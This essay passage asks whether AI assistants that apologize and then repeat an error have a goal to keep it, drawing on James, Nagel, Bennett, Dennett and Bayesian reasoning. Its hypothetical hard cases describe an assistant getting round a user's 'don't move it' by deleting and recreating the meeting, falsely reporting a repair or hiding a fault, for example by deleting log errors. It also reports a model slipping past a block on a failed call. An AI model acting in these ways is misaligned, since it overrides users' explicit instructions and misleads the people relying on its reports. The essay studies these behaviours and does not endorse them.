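For a first mistake, Anthropic's help pages suggest saying what is wrong without rephrasing the whole request. After two failed corrections of the same problem, Anthropic's guide advises clearing the conversation and writing a better first message that includes what the user has learned. The guide says this "almost always" works better than a long session full of corrections, but gives no figures. Because the advice combines a clean transcript with a better request, we can't tell which made the difference when it works.

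Robinson likewise recommends starting a new conversation when the agent "keeps making the same mistakes", but continuing the old one when the agent needs earlier context or the user is debugging something it has just built. Both recommendations often apply to a coding loop, in which case the user can start a new conversation and include the useful facts from the old one in the new request.

The runs with fresh context suggest that the files matter as much as the conversation. Claude Code lets users restore the conversation, the files or both to an earlier point, but it doesn't track changes the agent made by running commands. Robinson suggests undoing the agent's changes and starting again from a more specific plan.

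The calendar user would therefore do best to open a new conversation and put the appointment and the required format into one message, without the failed command. If the assistant still writes "March 5", it can't be copying its old command, so another new conversation is unlikely to help much.

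## Whether repeating an error shows stubbornness or a goal

A user who has corrected a chatbot three times without success may well call it stubborn, which implies more than repetition. A stubborn person holds a position, understands that someone is challenging it, and chooses to keep it. We would call it a habit, though, if someone wrote last year's date in January, apologized when a colleague noticed, and did it again the next morning.

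The apology makes it harder to call the calendar assistant stubborn. If its promise to use the format 2026-03-05 is evidence that it understood the complaint, the promise is also evidence that it accepted the complaint and gave up its old position. If the promise isn't evidence of either, we lose our main reason to think the assistant understood. It might have understood, disagreed and only pretended to agree, but the second "March 5" doesn't favor that explanation over others.

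The voice assistant that kept counting three e's in "seventeen" at least seemed stubborn, because it rejected the correction. Researchers have called related behaviour both "resistance" and "inertia". "Inertia" fits the evidence better because it describes behaviour that is hard to change and doesn't imply that the model holds a view.

A system can also have a goal without being stubborn. A homing torpedo steers towards a ship, but it doesn't hold an opinion or understand objections to one. So the assistant might have a goal of keeping its error even if it isn't stubborn.

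### Iron filings and Romeo

William James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, compared iron filings with Shakespeare's Romeo. A magnet pulls filings towards it in a straight line. If a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go around it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall is in the way, he climbs it or finds another route. The filings' path is fixed, so they reach the magnet only if nothing blocks it, whereas Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path. James took pursuing an end and choosing the means to reach it as the mark of a mind.

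The philosopher Ernest Nagel described two marks of goal-directed systems in lectures published in 1977. According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Nagel called a system plastic if it can reach its goal by different paths and from different starting points, and persistent if it makes internal adjustments that keep it heading for the goal despite disturbances. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates this with a mammal's blood, which stays about 90% water. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys and muscles change how much water they remove or release.

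Nagel did not count every useful automatic response as goal-directed. He excluded the knee-jerk reflex because it lacks persistence (Suppes, 2012, *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*).

The calendar assistant is persistent in the everyday sense, which differs from Nagel's. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) developed measures of both marks and applied them to bacteria and to a person following a heat source. They point out that studies of random movement use "persistence" to mean continuing in the same direction. A bacterium that swims steadily away from its food is persistent in that sense, but it isn't returning to a path towards a goal. Likewise, an assistant that keeps sending "March 5" isn't getting any closer to adding the appointment.

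If the assistant's goal were to keep the old date, however, the return of "March 5" after each complaint would look more like recovery from a disturbance. The assistant would be showing persistence without plasticity, because it sends the same command every time. Barandiaran and Rama add in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* that goal-directed behaviour ends in a meaningful way, which can include giving up for a good reason. An apologize-then-repeat loop may end only because the user gives up.

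A system may show both of Nagel's marks and still have no goal. Bedau points out that a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from any side and after any small push, but nobody thinks it has a goal. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring the forces or variables in the system to be independent of one another. On one reading, this means the system needs at least two independent restoring forces. Bedau replies that a steel pendulum hanging above a magnet is pulled back to the middle by both gravity and magnetism, and it still has no goal.

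### The argument against a goal to keep the error

The argument has three premises:

1. If a system has a goal and meets an obstacle, we should expect it to try other means.
2. In an apologize-then-repeat loop, the output stays the same after the obstacle appears.
3. Whether the output returns can depend on wording in the transcript, even wording that the model did not choose.

So repetition alone is weak evidence that a model has a goal to keep its error.

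If the calendar assistant had the goal of making the entry read "March 5", it could argue that this format is easier to read, look for a setting that allows it, or put "March 5" in the appointment's title. Sending the rejected command again doesn't help achieve that goal.

In experiments by Gumaan and by Nam and colleagues, planting an error in the transcript generally made the model more likely to produce it. A goal could explain this only if the planted text gave the model a goal to defend an answer it had not chosen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also kept reproducing planted programs that were correct, so a goal to keep errors can't explain its behaviour.

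This argument concerns only a goal of keeping the error. A model could have another goal, such as completing the user's task, and still repeat an error because it pursues that goal badly.

### Objections to the argument

Some goals require repeating the same action. Someone who wants to get through on a busy phone line dials the same number again, and a suspect who wants to reveal nothing keeps saying "no comment". In Woo and colleagues' experiments, the right response to a temporary failure was to repeat the call.

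The assistant's goal might also be just to write the words "March 5". The complaint would not obstruct that goal, and writing the words again would achieve it. This explanation fits the loop, but only because we chose the goal to match the output. To test it, we would need another prediction, such as that the assistant also writes "March 5" where no date is needed.

A system may also fail to try other means because it doesn't recognize the obstacle or can't do anything else. Gumaan's smallest models often had no useful alternative to the failed call. Failure to try other means is therefore only weak evidence that a system has no goal.

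A model doesn't always repeat an error exactly. When Gumaan blocked the exact text of a failed call, the model made the same faulty call with an extra argument, which got past the block. This change is only weak evidence of a goal, because the extra argument had no obvious purpose and the model only had to continue with the next most likely token to produce it.

James describes a similar puzzle with a headless frog. If someone puts acid on its right knee, it wipes the acid off with its right foot. If the experimenter has removed that foot, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes took this as a sign of purpose. But James also writes that a frog with only its spinal cord intact can make such movements almost as regularly as a toy jumping jack. So people can disagree about whether a behavior has a purpose even when the animal finds another way to get the same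 result.

#### Mechanisms and goals

Even if attention explains why a language model repeats an error, that doesn't rule out a goal. Nerves and muscles explain how Romeo climbs the wall, but he may still be climbing it to reach Juliet. If a language model has goals, it must pursue them through attention and its other operations.

Bennett (1993) suggests a better test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He accepts that each of an animal's actions may have a chemical explanation, but thinks we are still justified in speaking of its wants and beliefs if doing so groups behaviours that no single mechanical rule covers. He calls this the unity condition.

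One of his examples is an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. That rule describes everything it does, so we don't need a desire for food to explain its behavior. Another animal might get food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells. If its actions have nothing in common except that they tend to get it food, we have a reason to say that it wants food.

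The tendency to copy earlier text is more like the tentacle rule. It explains why models repeat errors, correct answers and even strings of random words, whereas a goal to keep errors would explain only the repeated errors. Copying doesn't explain every loop, because models also arrive at the same error again by repeating the reasoning that led to it. Still, a goal to keep errors would add little to these two explanations unless it also explained something else, such as attempts to defend the old date.

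#### Errors that don't depend on the transcript

The argument from wording doesn't apply to an error that the model derives again, because that error can return even after the failed attempt is gone. We would also expect this if the model had a lasting tendency to respond in a certain way.

But a settled disposition need not be a goal. Someone who always misspells "accommodate" isn't trying to misspell it. A model that can't multiply in base 16 will make mistakes in any conversation, but we have no reason to think it is trying to get wrong answers. The case against a goal is weaker for re-derived errors than for copied ones, because it depends on the model not using different means to reach the same error.

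#### A tendency to please

Training may give a model a tendency to please users, which could resemble a goal. It might explain why the models in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* apologized more often when users were harsher. (A simpler rule, that blunt complaints tend to produce apologies, would explain this too.)

A goal of pleasing the user explains the apology better than it explains the repeated error. The calendar user asked for 2026-03-05, so a model whose only goal was to please them would apologize and then change the date, if it could. If a user can't check the result, an apology may please them as much as a correction, so a tendency to please could contribute to the model's failure to fix the error without being a goal to keep it.

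### Dennett's reason to speak of goals anyway

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) offers a reason to speak of an assistant's goals without first settling what is inside it. We take what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards a system when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For instance, we might predict that a chess computer won't take a knight because it knows it would then lose a rook.

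For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations. We can choose whether to adopt this stance, but whether its predictions succeed is an objective fact.

By this standard, it can make sense to say that the assistant wants to add the appointment. A user who knows nothing about attention can then predict that the assistant will look for the date and ask for a missing time. The user would also predict that it will use the right format once they have explained it, but this prediction fails when the assistant keeps apologizing and repeating the error.

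Dennett also describes two other stances. From the design stance, we predict that an alarm clock will ring at the set time because someone built it to. If we pump the clock full of liquid helium, we have to switch to the physical stance and use the laws of physics. Similarly, when an assistant keeps repeating an error, we can often predict more from the transcript than by asking what the assistant wants.

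We could defend the intentional stance by saying that the assistant wants to keep "March 5", but this would be more useful if it correctly predicted something new, such as the assistant arguing for that format in a conversation where nobody had used it. Dennett's example of a lectern shows the problem with choosing a desire to fit behaviour we already know about. We can suppose that the lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilized world and believes that it is there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that.

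The assistant's goal may also be indeterminate. Dennett says that when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. The same might be true of an assistant that promises one format and uses another.

Bennett agrees with much of this but thinks Dennett is too quick to apply the intentional stance to simple devices like thermostats. A thermostat's behaviour follows a simple rule about temperature, so it doesn't meet Bennett's unity condition.

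Okasha asks whether statements about goals in biology are literally true, a human bias, or a useful way of thinking. Calling an assistant stubborn could be useful even if it isn't literally true, if it helped people deal with the assistant. But it may lead users to argue harder, and in a long argument the user may quote the error and the assistant may repeat it, which gives the model more instances of the error to copy.

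### How much a repeat should change our estimate

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that the model has a goal to keep the error, and $R$ the fact that it repeated the error after a correction. Then:

$$\frac{P(G\mid R)}{P(\text{not }G\mid R)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(R\mid G)}{P(R\mid \text{not }G)}$$

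The first fraction on the right is the odds before we see the repeat. The second is how much more likely the repeat is with the goal than without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start with a 5% probability that the assistant has such a goal. If it has the goal, it would repeat the error 90% of the time. If it doesn't, it would still repeat the error 80% of the time, because this model tends to write dates that way and the old command is still in the transcript. Seeing the repeat multiplies the odds by $0.90/0.80=1.125$, from 1:19 to 1.125:19, which raises the probability from 5% to about 5.6%.

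More repeats add little evidence of a goal. If five repeats each multiplied the odds of a goal by 1.125, the probability of a goal would reach about 8.7%. Five repeats in one conversation are probably weaker evidence than that, because copying can make a later repeat more likely even without a goal.

The result depends heavily on how likely the repeat is without the goal. If that probability were 5% instead of 80%, a single repeat would raise our estimate that the model has the goal from 5% to about 49%. We need the probability for this model, error and transcript, which may be high even if the model revises its output after most corrections, as many models do. It might still re-derive one particular error almost every time.

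An unexpected repeated error is a good reason to investigate, starting with whether the model can do the task and whether the harness passed the correction to the model.

Other behaviour could be much stronger evidence of a goal than repeating the error. Suppose the assistant responds to the complaint by changing the calendar's settings so that the calendar accepts "March 5". If an assistant with a goal to keep that format would do this 30% of the time, and one without the goal 1% of the time, our estimate of the probability that it has the goal would rise from 5% to about 61%. But an assistant that was only trying to add the appointment might also change the settings, so 1% could be too low.

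### Three hard cases

#### An agent finds another way to the same forbidden result

Suppose an assistant moves the user's Thursday meeting to Friday to make room for a new appointment. The user restores the meeting and tells the assistant not to move it. The assistant apologizes, deletes the meeting and creates an identical one on Friday.

This counts as the same error, because the user could send the same correction again. But the assistant reached the same result by a different method, which is fairly good evidence of a goal. That goal may be to make room for the appointment, with moving the meeting to Friday only a way to do so.

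Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright that suggests how to tell these apart. Freshwater plankton change their depth over the day, which Wright said keeps both the light and the oxygen around them fairly constant. Experiments with artificial light can show which of the two the plankton are following. (Okasha says that Wright's biology isn't quite right, but agrees that a behaviour's goal can differ from other effects that go with it.)

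The user could also free another hour on Thursday. If the assistant uses that hour and leaves the meeting alone, it was probably moving the meeting only to free up time. If it still moves the meeting to Friday, it becomes more plausible that its goal was to get the meeting off Thursday.

Even then, the assistant may not be stubborn. It could have understood "don't move it" as a rule against using the command that moves meetings. The user could test this by saying instead that the meeting must stay on Thursday at its original time. If the assistant shows that it understands this and still finds a way to change the day or time, there is a much stronger case for calling it stubborn.

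#### A model conceals the part it did not repair

If the assistant sends "March 5" again but tells the user that the appointment is now in the correct format, the report is false, but the assistant is not necessarily hiding the error. Models may write "I've fixed the format" simply because such a sentence often follows a correction, just as they may apologize without changing anything.

To show concealment, we need evidence that the report depends on what the user might find out. Bennett similarly asks whether a monkey that gives a warning call wants the other monkeys to believe that a leopard is nearby, or only wants them to climb a tree. To find out, we need situations in which that belief would lead them to do something other than climb. If the monkey also calls in those situations, the better explanation is that it wants them to believe a leopard is nearby.

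We could compare conversations in which the user sees the command with ones in which the user sees only a summary. If the assistant falsely claims a repair equally often in both, the claim may be a stock phrase. If it admits the fault when the command is visible but omits it when the command is hidden, it is responding to what the user can see. The evidence that it has a goal of hiding the fault would be stronger if it also did so in other ways, such as by deleting the error message from a log.

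If the assistant hid the repeated error, that would be strong evidence of a goal, and more worrying than an ordinary loop of apology and repetition. But the goal would probably be to look successful or avoid another complaint. We would suspect a goal to keep the error itself only if the assistant passed up a repair it could easily have made.

#### An error returns in every new conversation

Suppose the assistant writes "March 5" in every new conversation, even when the request states the correct format. It can't be copying its earlier command, but it could be copying an example that the harness puts at the start of every transcript, so we should check for one first. If there is none, the cause is probably a stable tendency in the model's weights.

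The frog experiment suggests testing whether the disposition is goal-like by changing the available means and seeing whether the result stays the same. The user could switch to a calendar that takes the year, month and day as three separate numbers. If the assistant enters 2026, 3 and 5, its error was probably just a habit of writing dates in one format. If it also adds "March 5" to the notes, the title and an email to the guests, we have more reason to suspect a goal, though the same habit could explain this.

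Some dispositions that return in every conversation would be much better candidates for goals. Suppose a developer trained a chatbot to promote the company's products, and it recommended them to every new user, chose different arguments for different people, and kept recommending them after objections. This behaviour would have both of Nagel's marks, and describing it as a goal would help us predict what the chatbot does next. If the chatbot only repeated the same slogan whenever someone mentioned shopping, Bennett's unity condition would give us no reason to speak of a goal.
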